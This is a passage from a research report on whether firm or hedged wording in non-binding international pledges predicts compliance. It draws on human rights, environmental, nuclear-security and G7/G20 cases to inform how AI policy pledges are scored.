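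But the institution could not take complaints from individuals. Antonio Viera-Gallo, a socialist minister, defended this by pointing out that such a power was "not indispensable" under the Paris Principles and that prosecutors already handled most such matters. The UN human rights office's representative in Latin America objected that every other institution in the region had the power. Human rights advocates were therefore arguing against a strict reading of a UN human rights standard, because regional custom went further. The government also kept the president's right to appoint two of the institution's seven council members, although the Principles weakly discourage government representation.

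The episode shows how hedged wording can serve as an excuse years later, in a debate its drafters did not foresee. It is harder to tell whether Chile would have allowed complaints if the Principles had contained "shall". The conservatives' fears were unrelated to the wording, and the minister might have found another argument.

### Rules on paper

Linos and Pegram measured what governments wrote into the institutions' founding rules, not how well the institutions protected rights. In a separate working paper, *Interrogating Form and Function* (2015), they acknowledge that many governments founded institutions with no intention of complying, and that opponents dismantled or undermined others because they were too effective. They also cite a study by Cole and Ramirez in which effectiveness depended on the kind of rights at stake and not on the institution's design.

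Other evidence suggests that the rules do matter. In the expert survey, institutions with more of the 22 safeguards received higher ratings for effectiveness, even in authoritarian states, though some of the experts ran such institutions themselves. Linos and Pegram (2017), in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, found that formal safeguards contribute greatly to effectiveness, and that handling complaints is particularly useful because it wins an institution broad public support. Peru's ombudsman, for example, received 16,478 cases in 1997 and 130,616 in 2016, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Twenty-five years later, how much do national human rights institutions matter?*

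So the drafters had made one of the most valuable powers optional. Firm wording seems to have helped spread whichever provisions they used it for, including those they chose out of ignorance.

### How far the result carries over

Linos and Pegram regard the Paris Principles as a hard test of whether firm wording matters, because the text has no legal force and a government that mistreats its own citizens need not fear that another country will retaliate in kind. They therefore expect firm wording to matter at least as much elsewhere. They are less sure that weak recommendations would be as useless in agreements that states negotiated themselves.

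Firm wording may matter less in other pledges. A government designs an institution once, and anyone can compare its founding law with the Principles, but a promise to publish safety tests every year requires a new decision each year, often from ministers who never made the promise. The nearest equivalent among AI pledges would be a promise to create a public testing body with certain powers, and even then we could infer little from the result about whether the body kept its budget.

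About ten years after the workshop, the institutions' own international network began to accredit its members and grade them on how well they met the Principles. An "A" brings speaking rights at the UN Human Rights Council. Linos and Pegram suspect that these grades helped the strongly recommended features spread. Firm wording makes grading easier, but part of the apparent effect of "shall" may come from the grading, so "shall" might help less in a pledge that nobody grades.

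Firm wording may also have discouraged some countries from setting up an institution. Linos and Pegram looked at a dozen countries that might have been expected to have an active institution but did not. Softer wording would probably have made no difference to most of them, but Linos and Pegram found tentative signs that China, Iran and Pakistan might have set one up sooner if the firmly worded recommendations had been more flexible.

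### When loose wording helps

Nobody can list in advance everything a new technology will do, which could be another reason for loose wording. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) argues that this justifies general wording but not vague wording. A general term covers a broad category, while a vague one leaves it unclear what is covered. If a park had banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885, the rule would not have applied to the motor car a year later, whereas a ban on "vehicles" would have. If the park had banned "unsuitable vehicles", people could have disagreed about whether the rule included cars.

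Canfil tested this on 450 law students and lawyers, who competed for about $25,000 in prizes by writing legal advice on an imaginary treaty that limited satellites. Some read a treaty with exact definitions, and others read a looser version. The satellite either resembled earlier ones or had a new kind of orbit. In half of the conditions, the writer's client was the government that had invented the satellite and had a motive to cheat.

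When the treaty used exact definitions, participants readily applied the limit to the familiar satellite but usually not to the new one. Their confidence that the limit applied fell by 4.8 points on a seven-point scale when exact wording was combined with new technology. Under the looser treaty, they tended to apply the limit to both satellites. Working for the interested government made little difference to their conclusions, but it led them to write more about credibility and less about the plain meaning of the text.

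The looser treaty mixed general terms with vague ones, so the experiment shows that general wording can work alongside some vagueness. It did not test vague wording alone. The experiment measured how lawyers read a binding treaty, and a government might ignore their advice.

Canfil's historical cases concern chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use in war of poisonous "or other gases" and "all analogous" materials. After the United States used powerful new tear gases in Vietnam, its own lawyers concluded that most countries thought the ban applied, and President Ford later renounced most wartime use of such gases. The much longer Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists substances by their structure, and its lists did not include Russia's novichok nerve agents. After the 2018 poisonings in England, states took more than a year to agree on additions to the lists. The second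 case is weaker than Canfil suggests, because the Convention also bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not.

None of this justifies adding "where appropriate" to a pledge. A pledge to "test every advanced AI model before release" is already general enough to cover kinds of model that nobody has built yet. Adding "where appropriate" would not extend it to any more models, and would give the government a reason to skip any of them. Canfil's argument does affect how coders should award the wording score's point for a definite act. If readers can agree on which models are advanced, a coder should not require a technical list or threshold, because the phrase "every advanced AI model" may outlast both.

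## Environmental declarations and what their wording predicted

The Paris Principles gave governments a design they could copy once. Environmental declarations are more like most AI pledges, because keeping them takes years of work by farms, factories and local councils that didn't sign them. The results are also measured in tonnes and hectares, so outsiders can often tell whether a government did what it promised.

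### The Aichi biodiversity targets

In 2010, the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted 20 targets for protecting nature, known as the Aichi targets. Three were due by 2015 and the rest by 2020. Governments agreed to write them into national plans and to report on them regularly, but the targets themselves have no legal force.

Green, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *Relating characteristics of global biodiversity targets to reported progress*, tested whether there was more progress towards the better-framed targets. Most of the 20 targets contain several promises, so they worked with 54 separate elements. They invited 441 people who knew the targets well to score the elements from 0 to 10 on six qualities, and 49 took part in early 2018, with 20 to 34 of them scoring each element.

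Green and colleagues then compared the median scores with two assessments of progress. The Convention's own 2014 review used a five-step scale. A 2018 draft by IPBES, an intergovernmental scientific panel on biodiversity, rated progress as poor, moderate or good.

The table converts the original regression coefficients into odds ratios. Each figure shows how much one extra point on a quality multiplied the odds that an element was in a higher progress category. An asterisk marks results that were not significant at the usual 5% level.

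| Quality | What it means | 2014 review | 2018 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Achievable with the time and money likely to be available | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Scalable | Applies globally, regionally and nationally | 4.5* | 7.5 |
| Unambiguous | Has one clear meaning | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Measurable | Data exist, or could by 2020 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Specific | Sets well-defined objectives | 2.4* | 2.2* |
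| Ambitious | Aims high enough to halt the loss of biodiversity | 0.5* | 0.4* |

Progress was associated with clear wording, but much more strongly with realism. Green and colleagues tested each quality separately, although many of the scores were correlated. Their results therefore can't show whether clear wording helped or whether governments wrote clearly where they already knew what to do. The estimates are also imprecise. For unambiguous wording in the 2018 draft, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 10. Ambition scores barely varied between elements, so the lack of a clear result for ambition means little.

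Hindsight may also have influenced the experts' scores, which they gave more than seven years after governments adopted the targets. By then they had probably heard which targets were going well, and those may have looked more realistic as a result. The test of measurability was limited too, because the 2018 draft gave no rating to nine of the 54 elements for lack of data. Green and colleagues had to leave these out, although elements without data matter most in such a test.

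Target 11 offers a closer comparison, because it mixes precise and vague promises. Governments promised to conserve 17% of the land and 10% of the sea, in protected areas that were well managed, well connected, representative of different ecosystems and in the places that matter most for nature. The experts scored the percentages high and the other elements much lower. Governments were on track to protect enough land but unlikely to deliver the rest. According to BirdLife's *A site conservation target for the post-2020 global biodiversity framework* (2019), many people regard Target 11 as the most successful of the 20 and give the percentages some of the credit.

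But the percentages may also have encouraged governments to protect the wrong places. Green and colleagues cite research showing that many protected areas lie in remote mountains where nature is under little pressure, and often miss the ranges of threatened species. A government that needs more hectares can add them cheaply in remote mountains. *Addressing the implementation challenge of the global biodiversity framework* (2020) argues that numerical targets in general divert resources from carrying out policies.

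Vague wording also caused problems. Target 11 let governments count "other effective area-based conservation measures" alongside formal reserves, but the parties didn't define the phrase until 2018. Before then, governments could not work out how much land they already had in this category, let alone plan to add more.

In 2020, the Convention's secretariat concluded that the world had fully met none of the 20 targets and had partly met six. Those six included the target that scored best overall in the experts' survey (Target 17, on adopting national plans) and the one that scored worst (Target 19, on sharing knowledge). IPBES had expected only 24% of African countries to achieve even Target 17.

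The limited evidence suggests that a target's precision helps predict whether it is met, but nobody knows how much of this apparent effect comes from how realistic the target is. The study can't test whether the choice of verb matters, because every target describes a result. It also provides little evidence about monitoring, because all the parties report through the same system.

### The North Sea declarations

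The countries around the North Sea began holding ministerial conferences in 1984, when they feared that pollution was doing irreversible damage. They started with general wording. In the *Bremen Declaration* (First International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea, 1984), ministers affirmed their "strong support" for binding rules on certain pollutants, "if possible as early as 1985".

Three years later, in London, the North Sea governments set a numerical target. In the *Ministerial Declaration* from this second conference (1987), they said they would "aim to achieve a substantial reduction (of the order of 50%)" in phosphorus and nitrogen between 1985 and 1995. The pledge covered only areas where these nutrients were likely to cause pollution. The nutrients feed algae, which use up the oxygen in the water when they rot.

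The *Ministerial Declaration* of the Third International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea (1990) used firmer wording for toxic substances. Ministers listed 36 substances and decided to "achieve" cuts of at least 50% in the amounts that rivers carried into the sea. For mercury, cadmium, lead and dioxins, they wanted cuts of about 70% from all sources, if the best available technology made this possible. They later added a group of chemicals called PAHs as a 37th item.

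The results come from the Fifth International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea's *Progress Report* (2002):

| Pollutant | Verb | Cut promised by 1995 | Position in about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | Aim to achieve | About 50% | Six states had met it, and Sweden had reached 33% |
| Nitrogen | Aim to achieve | About 50% | No state had met it |
| 36 toxic substances | Achieve | 50% or more | States had met it for many substances, but not consistently for copper, nickel, zinc and several others |
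| Mercury, cadmium, lead and dioxins | Achieve, if technology allows | About 70% | Most states with data had met it |

All these results date from about five years after the original deadline. In 1995, ministers gave themselves until 2000 to meet the toxic-substance targets they had missed.

The ministers' pledges on phosphorus and nitrogen shared a clause, verb, percentage and date, so the wording cannot explain why the results differed. Much of the phosphorus was in sewage, where treatment plants could remove it. Most of the nitrogen ran off farmland, so cutting it meant changing how thousands of farmers used manure and fertiliser.

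The clause would earn at least four of the six points in the wording score, one each for a definite result, a date, a named actor and a review. It earns the review point because ministers had agreed to meet again in 1990 to check progress. It gets no point for its verb, and the remaining point depends on whether limiting the clause to polluted areas counts as a condition.

British officials had not identified any area with a nutrient problem, so the 50% target did not apply to the United Kingdom. Yet the UK still cut its phosphorus by about 40%, more than Sweden, which was committed to the target. Countries measured their pollution in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that other states might also have made part of their cuts without a pledge.

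Ministers did best where some of them had already begun to act. In 1987, when several governments had already stopped issuing permits for burning waste at sea, they promised to end the practice by the end of 1994. In 1990, they brought the date forward by three years. They had also promised to stop dumping industrial waste by the end of 1989, with an exception for harmless material, and almost all of them did. The UK did not, even though the promise had a firm verb and an exact date that made the delay obvious. The other ministers only noted its new undertaking to stop by the end of 1992, with a possible extension into 1993.

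Precise percentage targets also left room for argument. Several states had no figures for 1985, the baseline year for their cuts. Some counted only factories, while others included harder sources such as farms and traffic. Germany reported a 41% cut in nickel. If it had left out groundwater, where much of the nickel occurs naturally, it would have reported 52% and met the target. All of these figures came from the governments themselves.

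In *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006) compared the North Sea case with efforts to control air pollution and fisheries subsidies. They found that governments agree to ambitious goals more easily in soft law, partly because it is flexible about who takes part and which industries it covers. Ambitious soft-law goals can also put pressure on reluctant states when they later negotiate binding rules. These claims are more limited than the one supporters of soft law sometimes make, that the North Sea proves precise political pledges work better than binding rules.

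Most of their evidence on carrying out the goals, however, favours binding law. Governments prepare and negotiate binding rules more thoroughly, and such rules often come with stricter checking. Skjærseth and colleagues add that governments could build similar checking into soft law.

Binding law did not solve the nitrogen problem either. The European Community adopted directives on sewage and on nitrates from farming in 1991, and ten years later most member states were still badly behind in implementing them. The directives make it harder to judge the declarations, because some states may have cut pollution to comply with European law rather than to keep their pledges.

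Such an overlap can be misleading. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* examines the UN's Sofia Protocol on air pollution, which seemed to have reduced emissions. The researchers compared emission changes under the protocol and under a European Union directive, and attributed the protocol's apparent effect to the directive. They suggest that the directive was more effective because the EU can enforce its rules. Anyone who studied the North Sea without accounting for European law could make the same mistake.

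Precision and monitoring probably mattered more than the verb. Without a percentage target and a series of conferences, ministers would have had little to answer for in 2002. Senior officials from the countries concerned, who wrote the progress report, called the targets for toxic substances "an important stimulus". The wording "aim to" was enough for phosphorus, but the same percentage and conferences achieved much less for nitrogen because it was harder to cut.

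### "Shall" and "should" in the Paris Agreement

Negotiators changed "shall" to "should" in Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement at the last moment. Under the final text, developed countries "should continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets", meaning targets that limit their total emissions, not just those of certain industries or emissions per unit of output.

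The change mattered most to the United States. A US president can join some international agreements without asking the Senate, which was unlikely to approve a new climate treaty. As Bodansky explains, American negotiators wanted obligations that the president could accept alone, such as those that were procedural, repeated what the Senate had approved in the 1992 climate convention, or matched existing US law. A new duty to adopt a national emissions target arguably fit none of these categories. With "shall" in Article 4.4, the United States might have had to stay out.

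A treaty can contain a clause that obliges nobody. Parties must carry out a treaty in good faith, but that only means doing what its clauses require, and a recommendation requires nothing. Boyle's *Some reflections* describes a view of soft law in which a provision's content makes it hard or soft, regardless of whether it is in a treaty.

Bodansky and Rajamani both rank "will" below "shall" in treaties. Coders of AI pledges should not copy that rule, because treaty drafters who write "will" have chosen it over "shall", whereas "will" is about as firm as the language gets in a political declaration.

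Even "shall" does not always create the duty that it seems to. Under Article 4.2, parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their national targets. Bodansky gives four reasons why this does not oblige any single country to meet its target:

- A country only has to "pursue" measures, which is less than carrying them out.
- Lawyers generally agree that similar wording with "aim" in the 1992 convention created no legal obligation.
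- The duty falls on "Parties" and not on "each Party", so it may be collective.
- The aim is to achieve the "objectives" of the targets, which may not mean the targets themselves.

This vagueness was deliberate. The European Union wanted a duty to "implement" the targets, but the United States refused. Many countries, including China and India, had already rejected binding targets like those in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. But the EU and the United States both wanted strong reporting duties and got them. Each country must submit a new target every five years, publish an inventory of its emissions and provide the information needed to track its progress.

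### What countries did after Paris

The Paris Agreement's duty to submit a new target is about as firmly worded as international commitments get. It specifies who "shall" act, what they must do and how often, and the conference that adopted the agreement also required countries to submit nine to twelve months before the relevant summit. Yet only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline of 10 February 2025. By the end of September 64 had submitted, and by the close of the November summit more than half had. Countries also had to file their first two-yearly progress reports by the end of 2024, but only about half had done so by early 2025. Most governments therefore seem to treat "shall" as a reason to file eventually, but not on time.

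The national targets for 2030 are not yet due, but in 2025 the G20 countries as a group were not on course to meet theirs. More countries file reports than cut emissions as planned, but this does not show that firm wording works better. Writing a report is far easier than rebuilding an energy system, and negotiators used "shall" for the reports partly for that reason.

*The Paris Climate Change Agreement* (Bodansky 2016) cites an estimate that the world would still warm by 2.4 to 2.7°C, more than the agreement's goal of well below 2°C, even if every country fully carried out the pledges it had made by December 2015.

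A broader comparison of climate-related treaties has similar difficulties. Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree*, scored five agreements for precision on six criteria, such as numerical targets, reporting and penalties. Countries were less likely to ratify the vaguer agreements, and those that ratified them tended to emit more carbon dioxide. But two of the five protect the ozone layer and set no limits on carbon dioxide. With only five agreements, the effect of vagueness is hard to separate from the effects of their subjects and dates. Kassab and Zaki's model also predicts that countries with stronger institutions are more likely both to ratify precise agreements and to comply with them, which is another form of the selection problem.

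There is little sign that the verb in Article 4.4 affected how much countries cut emissions. The United States had announced an economy-wide target before the Paris conference, so it was already planning to do what the clause recommends. "Should" did make it easier for the country to join, which brought a very large emitter into the reporting system, though the United States has since left the agreement twice.

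Bodansky argues that binding wording can backfire if it makes governments stay away or promise less. The Paris negotiators relied mainly on monitoring to keep countries to their targets, hoping that public reports would embarrass those that fell behind and help campaigners at home. Such pressure can work without legal force, and Bodansky gives the example of the Helsinki accord, whose regular review conferences drew attention to the Soviet bloc's human rights record. In the climate case, monitoring has made late reports and weak targets easy to see, but there is no clear evidence yet that it has made governments cut emissions faster.

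## Arms-control and nuclear-security pledges

The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 are a closer parallel to the AI summits than any of the environmental conferences. Heads of government met every two years, agreed on a joint text full of caveats, and brought separate promises about what their own countries would do. President Obama started the series to keep terrorists from getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials needed for a nuclear weapon. Leaders from 47 countries attended the first summit in Washington, and later ones were in Seoul, The Hague and Washington again.

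### Joint texts and "house gifts"

At the first summit, the leaders endorsed the goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Their communiqué and work plan set out many steps towards it, hedged with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "technically and economically feasible".

The national promises, nicknamed "house gifts", were usually more specific. Ukraine promised to remove half of its highly enriched uranium by the end of 2010 and the rest by the next summit. Belgium promised $300,000 to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security fund.

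Two American non-profits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, checked the national promises from 2010. In *The Nuclear Security Summit*, Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012) found that governments had completed about 80% of them by February 2012 and were working on another 16%. They counted 67 promises, but their country entries list 66, and the remaining one appears to be the IAEA's. They marked 53 of the 66 as complete, 12 as in progress and one as showing no progress.

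They did not try to check the communiqué or the work plan. They explain that these texts were non-binding, vague and full of caveats, and set no goals that anyone could assess country by country. But the national promises were just as non-binding, so the wording must have been why these texts were not checked. The hedged promises therefore have no figure to compare with the 80%.

The records have a similar gap for "gift baskets", the group pledges that some countries made from 2012 onwards. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) lists which countries joined each one but not how far they carried it out. A researcher who used only pledges with known outcomes would therefore miss most of the hedged wording from these summits.

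At the 2014 summit, governments declared that they had met the four-year goal, according to a later report also called *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016). Outsiders could not easily test this claim, because countries had rejected a common reporting form before the 2012 summit and each chose what to report. Countries did make progress. The number with weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015, but that count does not measure how well the remaining countries guarded theirs. Participants set up a contact group only at the last summit, and its tasks included assessing whether countries had carried out the communiqués (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2016).

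### What counted as complete

The completion rate depends on who counted and when. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015), which helped fund the monitoring, put it at about 60% after one year. Cann, Davenport and Parker later wrote that governments had kept more than 90% of 60 promises by the Seoul summit in March 2012, rather than 80% of 67. Some governments may have finished in the last few weeks before the summit, but the smaller total could explain most of the difference, since 54 completed promises would be 81% of 67 and 90% of 60. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reports that governments had completed over three quarters of the more than 260 commitments from the first three summits.

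Kutchesfahani and colleagues give a much larger number, 935 commitments over four summits. They drew the figure mainly from governments' reports on their own progress, and their counts of national commitments at each summit add up to well under half of it. The Arms Control Association calls the 935 "actions" in its press release, *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*. A list of what governments report having done cannot yield a completion rate, because it omits the promises they did not keep.

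Cann and colleagues were careful in their 2012 count, but they sometimes judged pledges generously. Norway had promised the IAEA $3.3 million over four years. They marked this pledge complete after less than two years because the IAEA had named Norway as a contributor, although the agency's reports don't give amounts. They also marked South Korea's promise to host the next summit as complete about a week before the summit opened.

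Cann and colleagues were stricter with hedged promises. Kazakhstan said it would "consider" hosting a training centre for nuclear security, and its president had promoted the country as a possible site. They recorded no progress because there was no sign of a centre. Australia promised to "move toward" ratifying a treaty against nuclear terrorism, and its parliament passed the necessary law in February 2012. They marked this pledge as in progress because Australia had not yet ratified the treaty.

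Several countries promised to ratify one or both of two nuclear-security treaties, so these pledges were roughly similar in difficulty. Three of the promised ratifications had firm wording, and six had hedged wording such as "move toward" or "accelerate efforts". These counts exclude the United Kingdom, because the list already gives its pledges in the past tense. By February 2012, governments had completed two of the three firm ratifications and two of the six hedged ones.

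This is the expected pattern, but nine ratifications are far too few to show much, and two of the six belonged to the United States, where the government needed Congress to pass legislation. The hedged promises did much better when judged literally, since Australia did move toward ratification and the Obama administration did send Congress a bill. A study of AI pledges should record both whether the government did what it said and whether it delivered the final result, which here was ratification. Using only the first measure gives hedged promises high marks for very little, and using only the second marks them down for something they never quite promised.

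### Promises chosen because they were easy to keep

The organisers encouraged leaders to present actions that their country would take "or had recently completed". At least nine of the 66 promises had been fulfilled before the first summit opened. Chile had shipped out its highly enriched uranium, Finland had received its promised security review the previous June, and the United Kingdom had ratified the treaty against nuclear terrorism in September 2009. Leaving out all nine lowers the completion rate only from 80% to 77%, so they don't explain the high rate.

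Pledges based on plans already under way are a bigger problem and much harder to count. An official who needs something for a president to announce will look for a bill that is about to pass or a project that already has a budget. This selection problem can produce a high rate of follow-through on pledges that have little effect, even if nobody is dishonest.

Payments to the IAEA's nuclear security fund show that follow-through can be misleading. All six countries that promised money in 2010 paid something, and so did at least nine (about 22%) of the other 41 countries at the summit. A promise therefore predicted payment very well, but the countries that promised were probably those that already meant to pay.

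The same doubt applies to ratifications. Between the first summit and early 2012, 19 countries ratified an amendment that extended the rules on protecting nuclear material to its domestic storage and use. Only three of them, Argentina, Germany and the United Kingdom, had made ratification one of their national promises.

Over a longer period, the number of summit participants that had ratified the amendment rose from 18 to 48 out of 53, according to figures from Kutchesfahani and colleagues. Among countries that did not attend, it rose from 16 to 68. Participants were more likely to ratify, but other countries were clearly moving towards the amendment too. The summits may have contributed to that wider movement, so countries that did not attend are not a clean comparison group.

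The summits probably affected when governments acted. Cann, Davenport and Parker write that governments sped up long-held plans to remove nuclear material so that leaders had something to announce. They also think countries wanted to avoid looking weak at the next summit. Finishing a removal three years early is a benefit if the material might otherwise be stolen, but it would not show up in a study that measured only whether the government had finished by 2016.

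Ukraine is a good candidate for such an effect. It removed about two thirds of its highly enriched uranium in 2010, more than it had promised for that year, and finished in March 2012. It also received American assistance, which was expected to exceed $60 million.

Neighbouring Belarus, which was not at the summit, made a similar promise in December 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium by 2012. It abandoned the promise in August 2011, after the United States imposed sanctions on Belarusian companies over political repression. The two countries had promised almost the same thing by almost the same deadline. Their relations with Washington explain the different outcomes far better than any difference in wording.

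Once the summits ended, governments no longer faced the pressure of a next meeting. Laura Holgate, who had led the American preparations, wrote in 2018 that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten" their leaders' pledges. This is one person's impression, but it fits the North Sea conferences, where ministers had a reason to act because they expected to meet again.

### The 2010 action plan on nuclear weapons

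Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet every five years to review it. In May 2010, they agreed on a plan of 64 actions on disarmament, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and peaceful nuclear energy. The plan's verbs range from "commit" and "undertake" to "are encouraged", so it seems well suited to testing whether wording predicts compliance.

Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson (2015), in *The NPT Action Plan*, graded every action by color for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign run by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Red meant no concrete progress, yellow meant some effort, and green meant that states were making progress and carrying out the action but had not necessarily finished.

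| Subject | Actions | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 22 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Non-proliferation | 24 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Nuclear energy | 18 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Only 23% of the disarmament actions were rated green, compared with 50% for non-proliferation and 61% for nuclear energy. Firm wording doesn't explain the difference. The disarmament section opens with three actions that use the word "commit", according to the text published by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. Gandenberger and colleagues describe the non-proliferation actions as neither very strong nor very concrete, and write that states were mainly asked to "stay the course". States did well on those actions because they only had to continue what they were already doing.

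The grades come from campaigners for disarmament, who may have been harder on the nuclear powers. But Mukhatzhanova (2015), in *Implementation of the Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions*, reached a similar verdict for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute. She found that overall progress on disarmament since 2010 had been "very limited". Her findings on individual actions allow a rough comparison of wording:

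| Action | Wording | Position in early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 3: reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons | Nuclear states "commit to undertake further efforts" | The UK announced a cut in 2010, and no other nuclear state has announced a unilateral one |
| 4, first part: bring the New START treaty into force and carry it out | Russia and the United States "commit to seek" this | Both were cutting their deployed weapons under the treaty |
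| 4, second part: discuss deeper cuts | Russia and the United States "are encouraged" to do so | Little prospect of further cuts |
| 9: ratify agreements on nuclear-weapon-free zones | States "are encouraged" to do so | All five nuclear states signed the Central Asian protocol, but others stalled |
| 21: agree on a standard form for reporting | Nuclear states "are encouraged" to do so | They agreed on one and used it in 2014 |

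Under Action 4, Russia and the United States did what they had committed to and made little progress on what they were only encouraged to do. This is weak evidence for firm wording, because the two governments used the stronger verb for something they had already arranged. Their presidents had signed New START, a binding treaty with inspections, the month before the conference agreed on the plan.

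Actions 3 and 21 point the other way. The nuclear states found it easy to design a reporting form, and they filled it mostly with already public information. China's report gave no specifics about its arsenal. Giving up weapons is much harder. The verb in Action 3 is also weaker than it looks, because promising to "undertake efforts" only means promising to try, so it would get no point for a firm verb under the wording score.

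Both monitors criticized the text. Gandenberger and colleagues found it difficult to measure progress on commitments to "encourage", "facilitate" or "continue efforts", and they regretted the lack of clear benchmarks and of an official monitoring body. The plan also lacked dates. By 2015, the nuclear states were calling it a roadmap for "long term action", while many other states thought the nuclear states were late. The text did not define the long term, so it could not settle the dispute. Many states without nuclear weapons wanted deadlines in the next agreement, but the 2015 conference ended without an agreement, as the Arms Control Association reports in *NPT Conference Fails to Reach Consensus*.

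Setting a date would not necessarily have helped. The 2010 conference also decided that the UN Secretary-General and three governments would convene a conference in 2012 on ridding the Middle East of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Mukhatzhanova considers the decisions on the Middle East crucial to the whole 2010 agreement. The organisers appointed a facilitator and found a host country, but the conference didn't take place in 2012. Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest in 2013, and the conference had still not taken place by the 2015 review.

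The organisers couldn't keep their promise alone, because all the states in the region were supposed to attend. The precise wording made the failure obvious. Distrust may explain why such a risky promise was worded so firmly, as it does for the later US–Soviet arms treaties.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, US President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Moscow and America's closest allies heard about the plan only hours before he announced it. Bush did not want a treaty and would not wait for the Soviet Union to agree. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar promises eight days later, and Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin promised more in January 1992. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of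 1991-1992*, calls the American measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States acted alone but challenged the other side to do something comparable.

The United States began to act within a day of Bush's speech. On 28 September, bomber crews at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases taxied their aircraft away from the alert areas. By evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert (Koch, 2012). The United States later brought home its land-based and naval tactical weapons and dismantled the land-based ones. Its total nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, but the initiatives may not account for the whole fall, because that period begins well before the speech.

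Russia moved tactical weapons out of the other former Soviet republics and off its ships, and says it has destroyed most of what it promised to destroy. American officials have repeatedly questioned whether it got rid of all its land-based weapons. The firm wording made Russia's promises clear, but outsiders can't settle the dispute because the initiatives provided for no inspections or data exchange.

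The American cuts are weak evidence that firm wording works without verification, because Bush commanded the forces he was talking about and his speech was close to being the order itself. He didn't have to persuade farmers or power companies, or even wait for Congress. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had their own reason to act, which was to keep control of thousands of weapons while the Soviet Union fell apart. Both sides might have made many of the same cuts without promising anything.

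The announcements may have affected the other side more than the governments that made them. Gorbachev's quick response suggests that Bush's offer influenced at least the timing, and perhaps the size, of the Soviet cuts. A public promise gave Moscow something to match and a reason to think it would not be disarming alone. Counting whether each government kept its own promise would not measure this effect.

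### Military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November, as Vergun (2023) reports in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. Much of its wording is soft. States "should take appropriate measures" to ensure responsible development and use, according to the text reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. UN Web TV's description of a UN side event mentions expert meetings, sharing of good practice and help building skills. These activities support the declaration but don't show that armed forces have changed what they do. There seems to be no public country-by-country check of the declaration, or of the non-binding texts from the later summits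 on responsible military AI, so nobody can yet measure how far states have followed through.

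## G7 and G20 commitments and the strength of their verbs

The University of Toronto's research groups have scored each government on hedged promises as well as firm ones, which the nuclear-security monitors did not do. The groups have also used these scores to estimate how much the strength of the verb matters.

### How analysts score a promise

For each commitment they check, analysts give every member +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply. They then average the members' scores and convert the average to a percentage:

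percentage = (average score + 1) / 2 × 100

In an example from the Global Governance Program's manual, seven of nine members get +1, one gets 0 and one gets −1. The average is 0.67, which is about 83% when the −1 to +1 scale is converted to 0–100%.

These percentages are easy to misread. A result of 50% can mean that every member scored 0, for partial compliance, or that half complied fully and the other half did nothing. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) report in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* that the G7 averaged 80% on 20 promises from its 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. But members complied fully in only 106 of the 160 cases, or 66%, while they complied partly in 45 and failed in nine.

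The scores measure whether a government did what it promised, not whether the promise caused it to act. A government that had already done what it promised gets full marks as long as it doesn't backtrack. If analysts search thoroughly and find no evidence of action, they give −1, which penalises governments that publish little.

Analysts normally assess the period between one summit and the next, so they have to decide how much of a longer promise a government should have carried out by the next summit. In one part of the manual, a promise made in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025 requires members to raise $20 billion in the first year. Another part advises against equal yearly shares for money, in favor of amounts that grow each year, so whether a government passes could depend on which rule the analyst uses.

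### Which promises analysts check

Toronto's volunteers can't check every commitment, so they assessed only 20 of the 148 they identified in the Kananaskis documents. G20 leaders made 2,725 commitments between 2008 and mid-2019, and the main study of their wording covers 277.

The research groups try to choose the most important promises and to cover each major subject and document. In 2025 they also considered the priorities of Canada's presidency, according to *G7 France*, a 2026 publication for the Evian summit. They may then consider whether members can comply within a year, whether reliable information is available, and whether the scoring guidelines would be easy to write.

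These are sensible ways to use volunteers' time, but they favour promises that are quick to carry out and easy to check, so the hedged promises in the data are probably clearer than hedged promises in general.

### Strong verbs and deadlines in the G20

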